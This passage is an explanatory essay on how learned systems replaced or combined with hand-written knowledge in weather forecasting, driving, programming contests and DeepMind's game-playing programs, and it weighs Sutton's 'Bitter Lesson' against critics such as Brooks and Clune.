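Hand-written weather models have a better foundation than Deep Blue's tables because people wrote physics into them. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the globe into a grid with 9-kilometre spacing and uses physical laws to calculate how the air will change. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and contains no physical equations. To forecast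 several days ahead, it repeatedly uses its own prediction as the next starting point.

ECMWF (2025) began running AIFS, a learned weather model, alongside its physics-based system in February 2025. AIFS was up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, though its grid was coarser, at 28 kilometres. ECMWF (2026) found that a second version, released in May 2026, also beat the latest physics-based model on snow cover and on waves several days ahead.

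Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the forecasts of early learned weather models as too smooth, without the small-scale features of real weather. This is probably because engineers trained the models to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two towns, each equally likely. If the model forecasts strength *s* for one of them, its expected squared error there is ½(1 − *s*)² + ½*s*², which is smallest at *s* = ½. The forecast with the lowest expected error is therefore a half-strength storm in both towns, even though the real storm will hit only one, at full strength. An ensemble can avoid this because its separate forecasts can put the storm in different places. ECMWF added a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts in July 2025.

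Although AIFS is a learned model, it also depends on physics. Each forecast starts from the same estimate of the current weather as the IFS forecast, which ECMWF produces by combining an earlier short-term forecast with about 60 million observations. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that learned weather models rely mostly on two sources for training: analyses from the IFS and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. ECMWF used no direct observations to train its newest learned ensemble.

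Learned models now forecast next week's weather from today's, at least for many purposes, but physical models still supply the estimate of today's weather. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) states that the aim is to combine the two kinds of model, and rules out replacing the physical one.

### Driving

Self-driving software has traditionally had one part that recognises what is around the car and another that plans what to do. Recognition switched to neural networks soon after AlexNet, for much the same reasons. Planning stayed largely hand-written for longer, although Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon had trained a small network to steer a van along roads from camera images as early as 1989.

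The best-known change in planning came with version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

It is difficult to say how much better learned planners are. Companies tend to compare their cars with human drivers, which doesn't separate the planner's contribution from that of the rest of the car. In nuPlan, a 2023 simulation contest that compared planners directly, a team from Tübingen won with a planner built mainly on simple hand-written rules for following a lane and keeping a distance. Learned planners have since narrowed the gap.

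Hand-written safety rules also have an advantage that average performance doesn't measure, which is that an engineer can check them on paper. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, published one such set of rules in 2017. It gives the smallest safe distance behind another car as

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ the speed of the car in front, *t* the reaction time of the car behind and *a* the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If both cars are doing 20 metres a second, with *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a*, *b* and *B* equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. Even if the planner is a neural network that nobody fully understands,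 a few lines of code can reject any plan that brings the car closer than the calculated distance. Where companies keep such checks, driving combines learned and hand-written systems.

### Competitive programming

The most recent case concerns a harness, since the model inside it was a learned one from the start. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with problems divided into subtasks and a limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its language model o1 with extra training in programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the procedure that people had designed for choosing its submissions:

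1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes code that generates random test inputs, and more code to check that those inputs are valid.
3. The harness runs the programs on 256 test inputs and groups together all those that give identical outputs. Correct programs agree with one another, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.
4. The harness scores each group using a learned measure of quality, errors on the tests and failures on the contest's public examples. It deducts something for every earlier submission from the same group.
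5. It submits the best program from the best group, going round the subtasks from the hardest down.

With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure added 57 points.

OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The harness for o3 was much simpler: the model wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned to check its own work. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs with those of its fast one. This check does some of what o1-ioi's hand-designed tests did.

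On Codeforces, a contest website, the hand-designed procedure raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214. The o3 model reached 2724 without the procedure, but OpenAI had also trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). The comparison therefore doesn't show that the procedure was a waste of effort, and there is no run of o3 with the procedure to show whether it would have raised the rating further.

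Other teams have kept designing such procedures. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method of grouping, ranking and submitting in rotation looks a lot like o1-ioi's. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds a designed loop of repeated correction to two specially trained models. A designed procedure seems to improve a given model's results, but a better model later makes it unnecessary.

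### Replacement and breadth

In speech, translation and vision, learned systems have replaced nearly all the hand-written knowledge of the task. Chess, weather and driving systems combine learned and hand-written parts. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributes the general shift toward learning to the growth of computing power. These seven fields are not a random sample, because all of them have plenty of data or an easy way to score an attempt. There is little push to replace payroll software, for example, with a neural network.

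Replacing a hand-written system with a learned one did not by itself make it general. AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories but could not describe one in a sentence. Stockfish's network scores chess positions, and AIFS forecasts the weather. These models are narrow, some of them as narrow as what they replaced. The methods were often broader than the models, as with AlphaZero. NNUE was used in shogi and then in chess, and the approach in *Deep Speech 2* worked for both English and Mandarin.

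The exception is o3, a general model. OpenAI also tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It solved 22.8 percentage points more of them than o1 did, with no special procedure for choosing answers. This is some evidence of breadth, but only within programming.

| Field | What learning replaced | Measured difference | What stayed hand-written | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
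| Speech | Linguistic rules, then phoneme dictionaries (1974–2015) | 16.0% word errors in 2014, the best published result at the time | Network design | Nearly full |
| Translation | Grammars and dictionaries (about 1990–2016) | 60% fewer errors than the earlier statistical system | Network design | Nearly full |
| Images | Visual features (2012) | 16.4% errors against 26.2%, on the same training images | Network design, rules for altering training images | Full for features |
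| Chess | Evaluation of positions (2020–2023) | About 90 Elo points at adoption | Search, choice of some inputs | Hybrid |
| Weather | Calculating the forecast (from 2025) | Up to 20% better on many measures | Physics behind the starting conditions and training data | Hybrid |
| Driving | Much of the planning code (2020s) | No clear figure | Safety rules | Hybrid |
| Programming contests | Choice of submissions (2024–2025) | 395.64 points against 213, with a stronger model | A simple selection rule for o3, full procedures elsewhere | Varies by team |

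## Why does learning overtake hand-written knowledge, and when does it not?

In the best-known answer, a short blog post called *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation, namely search and learning, ended up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers once called search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and called systems full of human knowledge "strong". In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Sutton said that the weak methods "have just totally won".

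### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's argument rests on four premises:

- Computation gets exponentially cheaper. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton assumes a doubling every 18 months, which comes to about a hundredfold in ten years.
- Search and learning can put almost any amount of extra computation to use.
- Built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and adding it is satisfying, so researchers keep doing it.
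- In the long run, built-in knowledge stops helping and can even hold back further progress.

The conclusion is that over any period much longer than a typical research project, systems based on search and learning overtake the others.

Chess shows how search uses extra computation. A program examines its possible moves, the possible replies to them, and so on. If it prunes well, each further half-move multiplies the number of positions by about six. A computer 100 times as fast can therefore search two or three half-moves further ahead, without anyone adding any knowledge of chess. A faster computer doesn't change the answer a hand-written table about rooks gives.

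Sutton counts Deep Blue's victory as a win for search, but Deep Blue also relied on a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge. Its victory is good evidence that search was powerful, but does little to show that the knowledge was unnecessary.

The claim that built-in knowledge ends up doing harm is also shaky. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, and his reasons why they do in practice are mostly about researchers. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. His one technical reason is that hand-written parts complicate a method and make it harder to scale up. But Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation was doing no harm when its developers deleted it, though it had become almost useless.

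Sutton's second argument doesn't depend on the price of computers. He thinks the world is endlessly complex, so people should stop trying to build in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only the methods that can discover such things. McCarthy's trouble with flightless birds fits this view, since someone could always think of another exception. If Sutton is right about complexity, hand-written knowledge would reach a limit even if computers stopped improving.

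He told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a hand-written system makes errors on 10% of cases, however much data there is, and a learned system has an error rate of *n*^(−0.25) after *n* training examples. With 1,000 examples, the learned system gets about 18% of cases wrong, so the hand-written system is better. The two error rates are equal at 10,000 examples, since 10,000^(−0.25) = 0.1. With a million examples, the learned system's error rate is about 3%.

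Now suppose the engineers halve their hand-written system's error to 5%. The crossing moves to *n* = 20⁴ = 160,000, so the learned system needs 16 times as much data, or four doublings, to catch up. If the supply of examples doubles every 18 months, that takes another six years. The engineers stay ahead only if they can keep halving the error at least once every six years, and each halving usually takes more work than the last because they fix the easy mistakes first.

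Everything depends on the exponent. If the learned error is *n*^(−α), the crossing comes at *n* = *e*^(−1/α), where *e* is the error of the hand-written system:

| Exponent α | Examples needed for 10% error | Examples needed for 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion |

A very simple learner shows where an exponent can come from. It answers each new case by copying the answer of the most similar training example, and its error is proportional to how far away that example is. If cases differ in only one respect, such as temperature, the examples lie along a line, and twice as many of them halve the gaps. If cases differ in two respects, the examples have to cover a square, and halving the gaps takes four times as many. With *d* respects it takes 2^*d* times as many, so α = 1/*d*, and an exponent of 0.25 corresponds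 to *d* = 4. (Neural networks usually do better than this, because they pick up regularities that copying ignores. Researchers find their exponents by experiment.)

Built-in knowledge can therefore improve a learner as well as serve as an alternative to one. Suppose the four respects are an object's width, its height and its two coordinates in a photograph, and the task is to name the object. The coordinates don't affect the name, so engineers can build the learner to ignore them. *d* then falls from 4 to 2, and the learner reaches 10% error with 100 examples instead of 10,000.

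This kind of help can be decisive when data is scarce. If doctors have recorded only 1,000 cases of a rare disease, the learned system in the example stays at 18% error, and a faster computer won't provide more cases. Sutton's premise concerns computation, but the curve depends on examples, and more computation provides more examples only where a computer can generate them. That is possible in chess, where a program can play itself, and in formal mathematics, where software can check a proof. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more.

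Real curves can also flatten. If faulty labels or missing information add a fixed 6 percentage points to the learned system's error, the system needs about 390,000 examples to reach 10% error and can never reach 5%.

### How much do people still build in?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that learned systems only move the human work somewhere else. His main example is the convolutional network, the type AlexNet used. He estimates that a network would take many orders of magnitude more resources to train if it had to learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. The calculation above shows how that could happen, since ignoring position cut the data needed by a factor of 100.

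Brooks also thinks some networks suffer because people built in too little knowledge. Humans see a stop sign as red in almost any light, an ability called colour constancy. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Brooks says no person would make that mistake, because speed limit signs are white. Researchers could collect enough labelled images to teach the network about colour, but he thinks that would be building in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-correction stage would.

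Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision networks contain convolution "and certain kinds of invariances", but he claims this is much less built-in knowledge than earlier systems contained. It is also less specific, since an engineer can use the same convolutional design to classify images of cats, tumours or galaxies. A commenter under Brooks's post suggests a good test of built-in knowledge, which is whether it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

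Brooks's argument is stronger when it comes to datasets. Someone has to label new images for each new set of categories, much as someone had to interview new experts for each expert system. Each task still requires human work, although labelling is easier to delegate, since most people can recognise a cat but few can explain how to diagnose meningitis.

He asks researchers to count the total cost of a system, including electricity. In 2019 a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Some computer architects were also telling him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Companies have since trained much larger systems, partly by buying far more chips. Much of the growth in computation therefore came from higher spending, not only from the falling prices that Sutton's argument assumes.

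It isn't always clear what counts as hand-written. The computer vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann described three-dimensional representations as the kind of hand-crafted structure that Sutton warned against. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) answers that depth is a physical quantity that instruments can measure, and that hospitals already treat CT scans as raw data. It adds that models trained on 3D data seem to need fewer examples, with some 3D generators using under a million objects and image generators using billions of pictures. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the models do different jobs and some of the 3D models had already been trained on ordinary images.

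### Did Sutton pick the winners?

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Like the fields in the previous section, all four have plenty of data or an easy way to score an attempt. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computation keep outperforming the alternatives, but asks on which problems. Four successes aren't enough to answer that question. A fair test would list problems in advance, including dull ones, and count how many had switched to learning after 20 years.

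The phrase "in the long run" makes the lesson untestable unless someone attaches a date or an amount of computation to it. If a hand-written system is still ahead today, a supporter of the lesson can reply that learning hasn't overtaken it yet.

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to test the bitter lesson on papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They had three language models rate about 200 papers from each year between 2005 and 2024, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper was scored from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including how far it preferred learning to engineering and how well its method would scale with computation. Average scores for those two rose over the period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for preferring search to human-designed heuristics didn't rise in the same way.

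A paper's total score was less strongly linked to its success. In most years, it explained less than 5% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), though in 2015 it explained 17%. Ratings for generality had no consistent relationship with citations after controlling for the other ratings.

The study is good evidence that vision researchers came to favour learning, but much weaker evidence that they were right to, because citations measure popularity, which can reflect fashion. No human experts checked the language models' ratings, which may have been influenced by which papers became famous. The flat line for search is hard to interpret because the instructions gave gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, as an example of search.

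The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a more direct comparison, which tested reinforcement learning methods on the same tasks. It found that general techniques for keeping training stable helped significantly more than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. People had designed both, so the result favours general methods over specialised ones but doesn't show that learning works better than human design.

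The most relevant test would plot each system's performance against the computation it used, but researchers often don't report the computation. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) collected results on a standard benchmark for finding names in text. It found 227 papers and 40 models, but only five of the models came with enough information to work out the computation.

### When mistakes are expensive

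An average error rate matters less when a single mistake can kill someone. On the curve in the example, a learned system would need 10²⁴ examples to bring its error rate down to one in a million. Confirming that it had reached that rate would also be slow. A system that fails once in a million trials on average has about a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure, so engineers would need about three million failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in a million.

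Engineers can replace much of that testing with a proof when a hand-written rule is short, like Mobileye's formula for a safe following distance. The proof fails if its assumptions about braking are wrong, for example on ice, and few tasks have such a simple rule. MYCIN was also hand-written, but nobody could prove that its prescriptions were right. This advantage applies only to the parts of a task that people can state exactly, so it is a poor reason to write a whole system by hand.

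### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people have cited "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton is ambivalent. He told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. In 2026 he called them a positive example of his lesson because they allowed such enormous scaling, but also a negative one because text from the internet will run out. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

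Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, programming and science, the knowledge that models can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit", and that new theorems are by definition not in the data. Human judgement can also limit a system, because if people reward it for advice that looks good to them, it has no way of finding better advice that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather use signals from the world, such as a student's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson.

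They concede, however, that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered Go, poker and StarCraft in simulators with clear scores but did not carry over to open-ended problems. Models trained on human text became far broader because that text contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. In their view, the field gained this breadth from human knowledge but lost the ability to make discoveries as AlphaZero did.

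One reply is that Sutton has changed his standard for what counts as built-in knowledge. Speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and vision networks learned from photographs that people had labelled, yet in 2019 he counted both as wins for the bitter lesson. He objected then to researchers working out how a task is done and writing that into the program, and AI companies don't write grammar rules into their language models. If human data now counts as built-in knowledge, then speech recognition and vision, half of his original examples, are mixed cases too.

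Patel argued instead that human text can be the starting point. A model trained on text gets some hard problems right, and developers can then train it further by rewarding right answers. He noted that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He agreed that people could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad" because they get locked into that approach.

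The evidence for Sutton's view is mixed. AlphaZero supports it, since it outperformed AlphaGo without using human games. But AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an early success of learning from experience, began with human proofs. Learning from scratch has worked best where the rules are simple and a program can play millions of games. In a field as wide as mathematics, a program that started with random attempts would almost never find a proof worth rewarding. Sutton has since stated his position more mildly, telling Sequoia Capital's interviewers that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

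Sutton is harsher about synthetic data (training examples that a program generates), which he calls "a big mistake". His former student and co-founder Khurram Javed argues in the same interview that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When an interviewer mentioned self-driving companies that train mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep correcting it. Brooks had argued against Sutton in 2019 that this kind of human work should be counted.

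Sutton also complains that a language model's parameters stay fixed once people are using it, so it can't learn a user's job the way a new employee does. Javed knows of exceptions, such as the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, which its developers update with data from many users at once. Updating a network on one example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton believes this problem can be solved, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on it. Even if the lack of continual learning is a serious gap, it is a separate matter from the bitter lesson, which concerns relying too much on human knowledge. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton wants.

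### Learning how to learn

People designed the learning algorithms in all of these systems, but Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, predicts that these algorithms will be learned too. He sees a recurring pattern in which researchers first try to program a whole system, then write some components and let the computer learn how to combine them, and finally let it learn everything. Computer vision went through all three stages. Fully learned systems often perform better, and they are easier to apply to new problems.

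Clune contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers invent building blocks such as convolution and attention one at a time, and must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. On the automatic route, they build an *AI-generating algorithm* (AI-GA), which learns as much of this as possible by itself. It would have to learn the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the system trains. Clune cites evolution as proof that such an algorithm can exist, because a very simple process produced the human mind, though with an enormous amount of computation. He thought the automatic route was somewhat more likely to succeed first, but was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual route to produce more useful systems in the meantime.

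In 2019 automated search had produced the best network on ImageNet, which he took as evidence that search would replace human design of architectures. That evidence now looks somewhat weaker, because most large language models use the transformer, which human researchers designed in 2017.

Learning algorithms are a better test. Sutton is known for a hand-designed one called *temporal-difference learning*, in which a program keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much reward will follow from each situation *s*. After moving to a new situation *s*′ and receiving a reward *r*, it makes the update

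*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + η[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)],

where η controls the size of the step and γ, usually just under 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a chess program captures a piece and its estimate of winning goes up, the increase immediately reinforces the capture, long before the game ends.

In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* called it an open question whether alternatives to the basic ideas of reinforcement learning could be discovered automatically, and introduced a method that learned both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts with minimal built-in structure had not yet succeeded. Its own method learned one function inside a framework that people had designed. The researchers then studied that function and used what they found to write a new algorithm by hand.

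Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, went much further. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Each agent in a large population plays a game. Its network chooses actions and also outputs some predictions, to which the researchers assign no meaning.
2. A second network takes in what the agent did, predicted and received, and outputs targets. The agent adjusts its choices and predictions towards them. This second network is the learning rule.
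3. The training procedure adjusts the second network so that agents using its rule earn more reward.

The first version, Disco57, learned its rule on Atari video games and scored 13.86 there, better than earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which is stronger evidence than the Atari score because they played no part in its discovery. A second version, Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments and performed better still. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions identified important coming events, such as large rewards, differently from the quantities people usually have agents predict.

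This is good evidence for Clune's claim about learning algorithms, at least within reinforcement learning. The history also resembles the crossover example. Learned rules with little built-in structure were failing in 2022 but were ahead by 2025, after researchers had used more computation and more environments. But people still designed both networks, the procedure for training them and the games. Goldie, Wang and colleagues note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that hardly anyone had compared the ways of discovering such algorithms, so it is unclear whether this method is the best.

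Another approach uses language models. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve wrote and revised the code of learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker, and kept the versions that did well. One resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, beat the best existing ones with a mechanism that the researchers call non-intuitive. AlphaEvolve starts from a language model trained on a great deal of human work on algorithms and improves on that work by search, whereas Clune imagined a process that starts from scratch.

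Clune considered the training environments the hardest part, and there has been less progress on them. He pointed out that a program will never learn to drive or write poetry by playing Go against itself, because the game requires neither. A system that generated its own environments would need some measure of which ones are worth learning from, and he doubted that anyone could define intelligence well enough for it to serve as that measure. Disco103 improved because people gave it more kinds of games.

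## Does building in less knowledge make a method work on more tasks?

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the clearest test of whether methods with less built-in knowledge work on more tasks. Over about ten years, the company's researchers removed that knowledge piece by piece and tried the resulting programs on more and more games. The series runs from AlphaGo, which played only Go and learned partly from human games, to DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

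### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess, and programmers never found a good hand-written formula for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo learned to judge this instead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe its three main learned parts:

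- A *policy network* proposed moves. It trained on 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet server, and it learned to predict the human player's next move 57% of the time.
- A *value network* estimated who would win. When the team trained it on the human games, it memorised their results and did badly on new positions. They fixed this by having AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each.
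- A *rollout policy* played out the rest of a game very quickly, to see who won. It was much less accurate than the policy network but more than a thousand times as fast, and it relied on small patterns of stones that people had designed.

A search program combined the three to look ahead. The policy network also received some hand-designed inputs, such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones. These helped only a little, since the network still predicted 55.7% of human moves from just the raw board and the previous moves.

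In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4-1. AlphaGo did not use a hand-written evaluation like Deep Blue's, but it played only Go and still depended on human examples.

### AlphaGo Zero and the self-play loop

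In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games, the hand-designed inputs and the rollouts. They also merged the policy and value networks into one, (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*), the same form that AlphaZero later used. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by *self-play*, which works like this:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so its first moves and estimates are worthless.
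2. In each position, the program runs 1,600 short simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, at every step choosing the move *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*). *Q* is the average estimate from earlier simulations that tried the move. *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates as likely and shrinks each time a simulation tries the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the way.
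3. The program turns the number of simulations that tried each move into probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. The program stores every position together with its π and *z*.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search.
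6. The improved network plays the next batch of games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3, but looking ahead shows that A loses a group of stones. The search might then run 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B, giving π values of 0.25 and 0.75. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these values, so next time it gives B the higher probability before any search. The next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The rules determine the result of each game, so the loop doesn't just reinforce the network's own mistakes.

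Those rules were the main knowledge still built in. The program needed them to work out what position each move would lead to and who had won. The network's input also had the shape of a Go board, and the training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Silver and colleagues list these as the knowledge someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn another game.

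After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The new program also had a better network, so the win doesn't show that human knowledge had been holding AlphaGo back. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the program's two networks into one added around 600 more.

AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent. It used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. The team also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely to imitate human players. This copy predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but the self-play version became the stronger player within a day. Human examples helped early on, as Sutton would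 expect, and then seem to have limited how well the network played.

### AlphaZero: from one game to three

AlphaGo Zero had less knowledge built in than AlphaGo but still played only Go. To cover more games, the team had to remove knowledge that was true of Go but false elsewhere. One example is rotational symmetry, which doesn't hold in chess because pawns move only forwards. By the test suggested under Brooks's post, this symmetry is good to build in for Go, where it rules out only wrong solutions, but bad for chess.

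In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues stopped exploiting board symmetry, assuming that every game ends in a win or a loss, and tuning the search to a single game. They still gave the system the rules and a hand-designed encoding of each game. For chess, the network's output covered 4,672 conceivable moves, arranged by starting square and by either the direction and distance of the move or its type.

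AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so no longer using the board's symmetry did no obvious harm in Go. However, AlphaZero had about four times as many training games, which may have compensated. The chess and shogi results are more surprising because the network's design suits Go much better. The network relates each point mainly to its neighbours, whereas a queen can cross the board in one move.

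*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But building in less knowledge doesn't necessarily produce the strongest possible chess program. Silver and colleagues thought some of Stockfish's hand-written search techniques would probably have improved AlphaZero, and left them out to keep the method pure.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

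AlphaZero could look ahead only because it had a perfect simulator of each game, which most real-world problems lack. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with three learned functions:

- *s*₀ = *h*(observations) turns what the program sees, such as a board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
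- (*r*, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*) takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*ₖ) outputs move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero.

To consider a move, MuZero applies *g* to its hidden state instead of moving a piece on a simulated board. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, because the functions are trained only to predict the rewards, values and good moves that planning needs. MuZero can therefore ignore a flickering background in a video game if the flickering doesn't affect the score.

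AlphaZero used the rules inside its search to find the next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero learned substitutes for all three. It still received the list of legal moves for the current position in the real game, which also enforced the rules and determined the result. The researchers also kept some settings different between board games and video games, including 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in video games. They did not specify how large the scores in each video game could get, so the search rescaled its estimates using the highest and lowest values it had found so far.

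The method now covered Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its median Atari score was 2,041% (again measured against random play and a human tester), compared with 1,921% for the best earlier method, which it beat in 42 of the 57 games.

Learning the rules had a drawback, at least on Atari. In Go, MuZero's learned model was as useful as a perfect simulator, even in searches about a hundred times as long as those in training. In the video games, searching beyond about 100 simulations did not improve play further, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model. MuZero also could not handle hidden information, as in poker, and its model allowed only one possible result for each action.

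### DreamerV3: one configuration

By this time, knowledge of particular games was one obstacle and tuning was another. Reinforcement learning programs have many settings, such as how fast to learn and how much to explore, and experts usually had to find new ones by trial and error when they moved a program from video games to robots. The chosen settings are built-in knowledge too, though less visible than a table about rooks. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove the need for this tuning.

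DreamerV3 consists of a world model that predicts what will happen, a "critic" that estimates future reward and an "actor" that chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. When DreamerV3 plays, the actor picks actions without search.

One reason that settings don't carry over is that rewards differ enormously in size. A network tuned for rewards of about 1 may become unstable when a game hands out 1,000 points at a time. DreamerV3 therefore compresses such numbers with the function

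symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) · ln(|*x*| + 1),

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. It also divides its estimates of total reward by their typical range, so that the same amount of exploration suits different tasks, but never by less than 1, because that would magnify random noise in tasks where rewards are rare. People designed these techniques, so they count as built-in knowledge. They are knowledge about learning, however, and say nothing about any particular game.

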